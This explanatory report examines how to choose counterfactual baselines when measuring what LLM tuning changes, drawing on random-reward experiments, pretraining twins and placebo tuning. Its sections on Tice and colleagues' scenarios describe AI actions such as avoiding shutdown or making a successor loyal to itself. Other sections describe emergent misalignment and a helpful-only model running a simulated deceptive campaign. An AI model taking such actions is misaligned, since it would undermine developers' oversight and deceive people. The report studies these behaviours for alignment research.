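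Shao and colleagues also repeated the training with different prompts, and the results support the critics on this point. The models trained with the first three prompts in the table ended at similar accuracy. If all three finished at about 78.5%, the measured gain would be 29, 23 or 15 points depending on the prompt. Much of the gain under the default prompt could therefore be achieved without training, by giving the base model a different prompt.

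### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that models can be sycophantic before training on human feedback. As in Yang and colleagues' later test, a fictional user with a short biography asked for the model's view. Larger models agreed with the user more often, and the largest (52 billion parameters) did so in over 90% of answers about philosophy and language research. Training on human feedback made little difference.

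In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran the test on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size. Two of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. These results suggest that the behaviour comes from tuning, whereas the earlier ones suggest that it comes from pretraining.

Both could be right about their own models, because the two companies' base models were trained on different data. The prompts were also written as conversations with an assistant, and how a base model responds to such a prompt depends on the conversations in its training data. Yang and colleagues' newer open base models agreed with the user 71–72% of the time, which is between the rates for the two companies' models.

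Neither side's comparison isolates the effect of the prompt. To do that, researchers would need to use the same base model throughout and vary how the conversation is presented. The effect could be large, since changing the introduction alone made Pythia refuse every harmful request.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A single attempt at each problem can also underestimate a base model, because it may solve a problem only occasionally. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

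pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

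Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The trained models did better at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

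In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach but does not teach it new ones.

The base models received no worked examples, so that examples could not teach them any reasoning. As a result, they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but they still solved hard problems when given enough attempts. This handicap makes the base models' lead with many attempts more convincing, and it probably exaggerates the trained models' lead with one attempt.

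With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but guessing does not seem to explain the base models' lead.

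Lower diversity explains some of the loss at large k. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better but still worse than the base model. Surprisingly, a small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

The paper reports similar results for code and for problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already been tuned. Only the mathematics results compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised scores at every k, so the supposed ceiling applies to reinforcement learning rather than to tuning in general.

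Later papers from 2025 disputed even that. In *ProRL*, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task, and reported that it solved some problems its starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. That starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so this was not a test of a plain base model. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning. By that measure, models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models on the AIME at every k they tried. This suggests that the base models reached more of their correct answers through flawed reasoning than the hand-checked samples indicate.

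The distinction between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one is also less useful for long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the task once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice nobody could have obtained the whole solution by sampling from it. Yue and colleagues tested small open models from 2024 and 2025, and their results do not set a limit on what longer training can do.

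### Random rewards

In their main experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the model, the problems and the algorithm the same and changed only the reward. The algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table shows how far each reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from its initial 49.4%.

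| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the 29-point gain from correct rewards. A researcher who ran only the usual experiment, with correct rewards, would attribute all 29 points to correct feedback. On this test, correct feedback added about 8 points more than random rewards did.

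The effect depended on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with several uninformative rewards, though random rewards worked less well on smaller models. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse unless the reward was informative. Many papers had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing such methods on other families too.

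### Why a coin toss might help

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. With their setting, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its starting value. A token at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% would reach it only at 102%, so the limit never applies. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

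For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share containing code rose to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, which accounts for 10 of the 21 points. (The true contribution could be smaller if the model had been using code mainly on easier problems.)

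The researchers tested the idea more directly by changing the prompt. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%. Shifting a model towards an existing habit helps only if the habit produces better answers, which would explain the difference between families. But code can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld the reward from answers that contained code.

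The evidence on clipping is mixed. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without it, though results varied widely and some runs improved by chance. In a much simpler test, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave a program two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was already more likely, while a standard algorithm did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping makes a model more certain of its answers but does not by itself explain the improvement. It argues that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because the model gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

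### Leaked test questions

Another explanation, for which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence, is that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included widely used benchmark questions. In one check, which Gupta and Joshi also report, models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the pretraining data, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

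Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were published after the models' training data ended, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But each contest has only 30 questions, and the 2025 questions may also be less similar to the problems Qwen was trained on.

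Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards produced large gains in some runs on problems that no model could have seen, which memorisation alone would not explain. They used versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training. On versions from early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. On later versions, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. On versions saved after midtraining had begun, some runs with random rewards improved greatly.

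To rule out differences in the answers, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from just after midtraining began. When the earlier version had written the answers, it went from 2.5% to 9.5% in its best run, and the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. The difference must therefore come from the models.

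The best runs overstate the effect, however. The average gains across all 16 runs were only 0.6 and 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires an answer key, which reintroduces information about the correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that a small random push can sometimes bring out an ability the model has but seldom uses, but it does not show that random rewards are a dependable training method.

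The prompt also mattered in another experiment, in which Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions used in training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and in October 2026 Gupta and Joshi still treat the question as open. In a February revision, Shao and colleagues put more weight on clipping than they had at first and warn that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability. In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues link many of the odd results to models that can already do the task well. Leakage probably accounts for part of the gain in Qwen's benchmark scores, but the OLMo results need another explanation. Under all the explanations,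 most of what the training appears to add comes from the base model.

Base models with the same score can still have different starting points. Two OLMo versions that Mao and colleagues tested both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. In a before-and-after comparison, the training would appear to add 5 points to one version and 51.5 to the other.

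### Four base models that differ in what they read about AI

The reward experiments take the base model as given. Testing whether its own behaviour is neutral requires changing what it learned from, which means pretraining several models from scratch. Tice and colleagues did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text and a midtraining mix of 50 billion tokens. Only the material about AI was meant to differ:

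- The *unfiltered* model learned from the ordinary data, including news, fiction and research about dangerous AI.
- For the *filtered* model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most text about AI. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents.
- The third model learned from the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
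- The fourth received about the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

The synthetic documents took many forms, including news articles, lectures, textbook passages and film plots. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The models answered as an AI assistant, and the researchers averaged the results over eight prompt formats and both orders of the options.

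The researchers had written synthetic documents for the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts. They held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether the effects would carry over. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Base model | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
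| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

On the matching scenarios, the four base models range from 9% to 51%, and none is obviously the neutral one. The unfiltered model is most like an ordinary base model, but its 45% partly reflects how people write about AI. Removing that writing lowered the rate by 14 points, while adding stories about aligned AI lowered it by 36.

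A model that ignored the scenarios and chose at random would score 50%. So would a model that chose by answer letter, because the scores are averaged over both orders of the options, as in the survey experiments. The unfiltered model's 45% and the misaligned-stories model's 51% are both close to that, so they may reflect indifference more than a preference for bad behaviour. The two low scores are stronger evidence, because a model must distinguish the options to choose the aligned one 69% or 91% of the time.

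### The same tuning from different starting points

Tice and colleagues then tuned all four models identically, using supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of responses. Both datasets included examples about safety. The differences between the models shrank but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the aligned-stories model 9%.

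Without that instruction, the aligned-stories model chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time after tuning, up from 9% before. Tuning made this model slightly worse but the unfiltered model better. Two researchers who each tested only one of these models would reach opposite conclusions about whether the tuning reduces or increases misaligned choices, although both would have measured their model correctly.

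Tice and colleagues attribute this pattern to a mismatch in the data. The safety examples in tuning mostly concern users who want something harmful, while the scenarios concern an AI that might deceive people or seek power. The same pattern would appear if tuning moved every model towards a common rate. For example, if it moved each model a quarter of the way towards 25%, a model at 45% would fall to 40% and a model at 9% would rise to 13%. Supervised fine-tuning can have this effect because it trains a model to match the proportions in its data.

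Such a pull can't explain the misaligned-stories model, though. It was the worst before tuning, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. They had only one training run for each set of data, so the result could also be due to chance. Either way, the base models' ranking would not have predicted the ranking after tuning.

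In another variant, the researchers added aligned stories only at the very end of base-model training, using about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the original amount. After tuning, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% of the model that had seen such stories from the beginning. Developers choose what goes into this last stage, so even a small late addition can change the baseline used to judge the effects of tuning.

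### How far these results reach

In the test, a model picks one of two written actions. Choosing the better description is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, which models of this size cannot manage. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their scores measure inclinations, not the ability to carry anything out. Their tuning also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and training for long reasoning, both now common.

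The synthetic documents may also have trained the model for the specific test it was given. Each matching scenario had more than 2,700 documents on average, all describing the kind of choice the model would later face. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out scenarios is good evidence against simple memorisation. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format, so a model that had learned to recognise the more scrupulous option could do well on both. The misaligned stories had no effect on the held-out set, so their smaller effect on the matching scenarios may not generalise at all.

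The aligned-stories model was also slightly less able after tuning. It averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, with drops of 11 points on two of the tests. This does not explain its low rate of misaligned choices, because a less able model should choose more randomly, which would move that rate towards 50%.

Another experiment suggests that the effects of added documents do not always survive tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI to compassion for animals. The trained model scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After further tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared.

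Their comparison is less controlled than Tice and colleagues' experiment. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant training tokens as the answers did, and models from the same Gemini version wrote the documents and graded the test. The comparison also started from Llama's tuned version, so it is direct evidence of how fragile a late addition to a tuned model can be, but only indirect evidence of what would happen to a base model. Tice and colleagues' late-stage variant had about 100 times as much synthetic text, which may be why its effect lasted through a much longer round of tuning.

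## What a proper counterfactual baseline would be

The effect of an intervention is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, all else being equal. A *counterfactual baseline* is the model that would exist if the developers had left out one specific intervention and done everything else the same way. A researcher therefore has to specify the intervention before choosing a baseline.

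Write Y(D, T, P) for a model's score on some test, where D is the data for pretraining and midtraining, T is the tuning and P is the prompt. T = 0 means no tuning. Comparing a tuned model with its base model measures

Y(D, T, P) − Y(D, 0, P)

The pretraining data, D, is the same in both terms, so the difference cannot show the effect of that data. The prompt, P, is the same only if the researcher keeps it fixed across both models. If the tuned model gets a chat template and the base model gets plain text, the difference combines the effects of tuning and prompt. The tuning, T, changes from nothing to the whole recipe at once.

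The effect of a prompt is Y(D, T, P₁) − Y(D, T, P₀), with the weights held fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains an example. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without standing instructions and 94% with the default instructions of Anthropic's app. The gap is too large to be explained by the margins of error, which are 14 and 7 points. Someone comparing Fable 5.1 with its base model would have missed this effect or attributed it to tuning.

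Measuring the effect of a change in the data, Y(D₁, T, P) − Y(D₀, T, P), requires a second base model. The effects also need not be additive. Tice and colleagues found that the same tuning improved one base model and made another slightly worse, so a measured effect of tuning applies only to the base model on which it was measured.

### The assistant a developer would otherwise release

A company that decided against a particular safety measure would usually still release a tuned assistant, so the raw base model is seldom the right baseline for judging that measure.

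Let S be the safety training under study and R the rest of the tuning. The usual comparison then splits into two parts:

Y(D, R + S, P) − Y(D, 0, P) = [Y(D, R + S, P) − Y(D, R, P)] + [Y(D, R, P) − Y(D, 0, P)]

The first bracket is the effect of the safety training, and the second is the effect of everything else. Suppose a base model refuses 35% of harmful requests, an assistant trained only to be helpful refuses 5%, and the finished assistant refuses 95%. The usual comparison gives a rise of 60 percentage points, but the safety training added 90 points, because the rest of the tuning had removed 30.

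Developers call the assistant in the middle a *helpful-only* model. Anthropic makes them to find out what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. In one test, the model receives tools for simulated social media platforms and has to run a deceptive political campaign over several simulated weeks. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the test's two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part.

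A base model would have been a poor substitute here because it would probably have failed for lack of the ability to carry out a long task with tools. From that failure, a researcher might have concluded that safety training had little harmful behaviour to prevent. The helpful-only version shows that the finished model had the ability but declined to use it, at least against simulated targets.

However, helpful-only models do not always isolate the effect of S. Anthropic describes its version in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having "reduced harmlessness training", so some of S may remain. Researchers make other helpful-only models by training finished assistants to comply with harmful requests. This adds an intervention instead of leaving one out, and it may change other behaviour too.

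Outside researchers cannot remove a component from a tuning recipe they have not seen. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to stop models from refusing harmless requests, also tested the official tuned versions of the models it studied. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The researchers could not tell why, because the developers had not published their tuning data. They based their main analysis on base models they tuned themselves, which let them control what differed between versions.

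### Candidate baselines

The table compares seven possible baselines. The first five are models, and the last two are standards that a researcher can apply to any model.

| Baseline | What a researcher can measure with it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint just before tuning | The total effect of tuning | Almost nothing, if the developer has released it | Combines all tuning stages; may already contain instruction data |
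| An earlier checkpoint without instruction data | The combined effect of tuning and late base training | Almost nothing, if the developer has released it | Has also had less training of every other kind |
| The same tuning without the studied component | The effect of that component | Another tuning run | Requires the full recipe; also shortens the training |
| The same tuning with placebo data or rewards | The effect of the component's content, apart from the extra training | Another tuning run and matched data | The placebo may have effects of its own |
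| A twin pretrained on filtered or older text | The effect of the text that differs | Another pretraining run | The two sets of text usually differ in several ways |
| A sample of human answers | Each model's distance from a named group of people | A survey or experiment | Someone must choose the group; cannot show the cause of a difference |
| A stated target, such as equal probabilities | Each model's distance from the target | Almost nothing | Someone must justify the target; cannot show the cause of a difference |

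An earlier checkpoint differs from the final base model in more than its instruction data, even though it can look like a purer version of that model. Arcee AI took TrueBase from an earlier point in the training run than its final base model, before *learning-rate annealing*, in which developers gradually shrink the weight updates towards the end of training. If the final base model refuses more requests than TrueBase, the cause could be the instruction data, the extra training text or the annealing.

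A cleaner design starts two runs from the same checkpoint and includes the instruction data in only one of them. Olmo 3's developers did this when they tested their midtraining mix, though they measured only the models' abilities.

### Placebo tuning

Leaving out a component of tuning also reduces the total amount of training. If the component was 10,000 examples of safe answers, a model tuned without them receives fewer updates and is trained on fewer well-written responses. To control for this, researchers can replace the 10,000 examples with others of the same length, format and quality that lack the feature under study, much as a drug trial gives its control group a placebo.

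Suppose safety training lowers the diversity of a model's answers from 0.50 to 0.30 on some scale, and the same amount of training on polite answers about cooking lowers it to 0.35. Most of the loss then comes from training on uniform, polished answers, and only 0.05 comes from the content of the safety examples. None of the before-and-after studies of diversity included a control like this, so they cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of training on assistant-style answers in general.

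Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in many other areas, shows why this design is useful. OpenAI fine-tuned models to give wrong answers in a single field, then asked them open-ended questions on other subjects and used a second model to judge what percentage of the answers were misaligned. Training on wrong answers in any one of many fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The comparison with correct answers rules out the possibility that any narrow fine-tuning would have had this effect, which OpenAI could not have done by only comparing each model before and after training on wrong answers.

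OpenAI also saw the effect when it used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for giving wrong information or writing insecure code. The effect was strongest in a helpful-only version of the model. Leaving out safety training can therefore change how a model responds to later training, as well as how often it refuses requests.

A placebo reward, such as the coin toss Shao and colleagues used, works the same way. The value of correct feedback is the gain from correct rewards minus the gain from random ones.

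Inert training data is harder to find than an inert pill, because correct answers teach a model to be correct and polite answers about cooking teach it to be polite. A researcher can use two or three different placebo datasets to check whether the result depends on the choice of placebo.

### Twins with different pretraining text

To measure the effect of part of the pretraining data, researchers need a *twin*, a second model that differs only in that part. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models to test whether removing text about dangerous biology keeps a model from learning it. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, explains in its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that the models had identical settings apart from the data, which allows causal claims about the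 filtering.

The filter first looked for documents with at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The strictest version removed all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which put the ones it judged harmless back into the training data. With the milder version, the model's score on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons fell almost to the level of guessing, without notable losses elsewhere.

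The filtered models still lacked much of the knowledge after the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas a model with a safeguard added after pretraining recovered it after a small amount of such training. Unlike the twin, which never learned the material, the base and tuned models both learned it, and the tuned model was then trained to withhold it. Comparing those two models could not have shown this difference.

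Even this comparison does not hold everything else exactly equal. A keyword filter removes harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and O'Brien and colleagues say they erred on the side of removing too much. The filtered models also had to be trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach 550 billion tokens. The milder filter reduces these problems because the researchers replaced the documents it removed from the last stage with harmless ones containing similar terms, which kept the share of science about the same.

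Other twins are trained only on text written before a certain date. They are attractive as baselines because text from 1930, for example, can't contain a chatbot's answers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several similar projects. Ranke-4B has versions with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for every year from 1999 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Descriptions of events after its cut-off are less predictable to TypewriterLM than descriptions of earlier events, while predictability changes little over time for the modern model Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the cut-off mostly works.

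Of these, talkie is the closest to a controlled experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" trained on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation. The paper asks how much of what researchers know about language models is really about the web, which is close to the question here.

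The twins differ in more than the dates of their training text. The old text comes from scanned books, newspapers, patents and court cases. In a separate test, models trained on standard machine transcriptions were only 30% as efficient as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. talkie also scored lower than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. A difference in behaviour between the twins could therefore come from scanning errors, the kinds of documents, or when the text was written.

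Modern material can also get into the training data. talkie picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War because some documents had wrong dates or later introductions. Tuning added more modern influence, because a current Claude model judged talkie's answers and another supplied half of the conversations for a later round. After this process, a smaller version wrote in lists, like a web article. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states formally that a model stays free of later information only if both its pretraining text and its instruction data predate the cut-off.

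ChronoGPT's yearly versions could help test whether chatbot text in the training data affects base models, since some versions predate ChatGPT's release and others follow it. If the 2024 version refused requests in a chatbot's style and the 2021 version did not, chatbot text would be an obvious possible cause, but the later version would also have been trained on three more years of other text. A better test would replace the machine-written pages in the 2024 data with human-written pages from the same years, though identifying the machine-written pages would depend on an imperfect detector.

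None of these twins is neutral in the sense of representing people fairly. The writers whose work survives from before 1931 were probably an even narrower group than the people who write on the web today. A twin is useful because the researcher knows how it differs from the other model.

### Random numbers: the target is known

If a user asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, each number should come up one time in eleven, or about 9%, so finding the baseline doesn't require a survey or an extra model. Suppose a base model chooses 7 in 20% of its answers and its tuned version chooses it in 60%. The base model is 11 points too high and the tuned model 51, so tuning added 40 points to an existing error. West and Potts's base models also favoured 7, and a researcher who treated those models' answers as correct would have missed the error that was there before tuning.

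The target depends on the purpose, though. People also favour 7, so someone who wants a model to imitate them needs a sample of people's choices instead.

### Political opinion: someone must choose the population

For questions of opinion, surveys can serve as the target, since there is no mathematical one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as a stated group of people does. A model can therefore meet the definition only for a particular group. They leave open which group would be the target for a general-purpose model like ChatGPT.

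The choice of baseline can decide whether tuning looks harmful. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another agree with a statement. A base model agrees 50% of the time and its tuned version 65%. Tuning has moved the model closer to the first country, from 20 points away to 5, and further from the second, from 20 points away to 35. A researcher who used the base model as the neutral point would report a 15-point distortion and could not say whether it was for better or worse.

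Sorensen and colleagues compared several models with answers to international surveys. The table gives the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is zero for identical distributions.

| Model | US, base | US, tuned | Japan, base | Japan, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, tuned as Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned as Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
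| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The base models were closer to people in every row. But the American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from both countries, so an American sample would have matched Japanese opinion better than any of these base models did.

The first two rows also show how much depends on the tuning recipe. Alpaca and Tulu started from the same base model, but one moved 0.03 further from the American answers and the other moved 0.14 further. As in other multiple-choice tests, evenly split answers may account for some of the base models' advantage.

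Matching a population may also be the wrong aim for an assistant. Sorensen and colleagues describe two alternatives. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and a *steerable* one adopts a particular viewpoint on request. A base model that argues for each side in half of its samples could match an evenly divided country perfectly, but it would still give each user a one-sided answer. A tuned model that always summarises both sides would not match the country's proportions, but it would do well by the Overton pluralistic standard.

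A developer can turn an aim like this into a stated target. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite political sides, and another Claude model judges whether the responses to each pair are comparable in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, and its predecessor scored 94.9%. The test requires no base model, which could not reliably carry out the requests. The scores depend on the judge and on the assumption that both sides deserve equal treatment, and they don't show which part of the training caused the difference.

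### Refusals: no neutral rate exists

Base models refuse harmful requests at different rates, and there is no reason to treat any one model's rate as the natural one. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B on the same collection of requests.

Developers can also change the rate through the pretraining data alone. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attacks meant to obtain harmful answers succeeded 44% of the time against an ordinary base model and 11% against one whose pretraining included safety measures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which lowered the rate on a different test from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second variant.

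If later tuning brought both models in the first pair down to 5%, a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of 39 points for the ordinary model and 6 for the safer one. The safer model's developer would appear to have the weaker tuning, despite having done more for safety overall.

Using a sample of people as the baseline does not solve this problem. People do refuse to help with crimes, but how often they refuse depends on who is asking and whether the person asked is a friend, a pharmacist or a stranger. No group's refusal rate is obviously the one a chatbot should have.

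Developers can instead set a target for each kind of request. Anthropic scores refusals of harmful requests separately from help with acceptable ones. As a coding agent, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of requests that were harmless or had legitimate uses. A single refusal rate would hide the difference between how it treats the two kinds, since a model that refused half of all requests at random could have the same overall rate. A helpful-only version is still the right comparison for finding out what the safety training contributed.

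### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Some researchers think no model could serve as a neutral baseline on politics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. They add that moderate views are also a political position, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also difficult to check, they say, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer.

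"Neutral" has several meanings, which is part of the difficulty. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) discusses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Roughly, a neutral procedure relies on no contested value, a neutral aim is not meant to favour any view, and a neutral effect leaves no view stronger than before. According to the paper, Rawls held that the three cannot all be satisfied and that neutrality of effect is impossible, because institutions always influence which views do well.

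A baseline for measuring distortion needs to be neutral in its result, even if its developers had neutral aims. The best argument that a base model is neutral is that its developers mostly wanted to predict text, and few set out to favour a party. But a quality filter can change the balance of views in a corpus even if nobody wanted it to.

The philosophical argument does not rule out a narrower, statistical kind of neutrality. Researchers can measure, as a matter of fact, whether a model agrees with a statement as often as Japanese adults do, and how large any gap is. People make the contested value judgments earlier, when they choose Japanese adults as the comparison group, write the question and decide that matching the group is desirable.

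Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, openly labelling a bias, and having many models with different leanings. Each has drawbacks. For example, refusing treats all sides alike but leaves the user without help, and presenting every view can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

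They also point out that a model can be neutral on average and biased in a particular answer, which applies directly to sampling from a base model. Sorensen and colleagues similarly accept that a pluralistic answer may never be completely neutral, but argue that it can be fairer than a single view. On either account, a researcher can say that one model is closer than another to a stated ideal, and the base model has no special status in that comparison.

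### Cost and closed models

The usual objection to better controls is their cost, and it is valid for a second pretraining run at the largest scale. Few organisations would pay for one just to have a control. Arcee AI pretrained Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours, and put the cost of its whole effort, which produced four models, at $20 million.

Most of the controls in the table take much less compute. For the largest Olmo 3, repeating all of the tuning without one component would take roughly 9 days, and repeating only the last stage would take less. Researchers can also test a change late in base training without repeating the earlier training. Olmo 3's midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, so running two versions of midtraining from one checkpoint adds little to the total compute.

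Twins can also be small. Each twin that Tice and colleagues trained took about an eightieth of Trinity Large's chip-hours, though on older chips. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filter used less than 1% of the computation for training, and they have released their models, so others can tune and test them without pretraining their own. Fittschen, Li and colleagues studied how language changes over time in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They found that training small models from scratch on text from one period took less computation than fine-tuning an existing large model, and kept the periods better separated.

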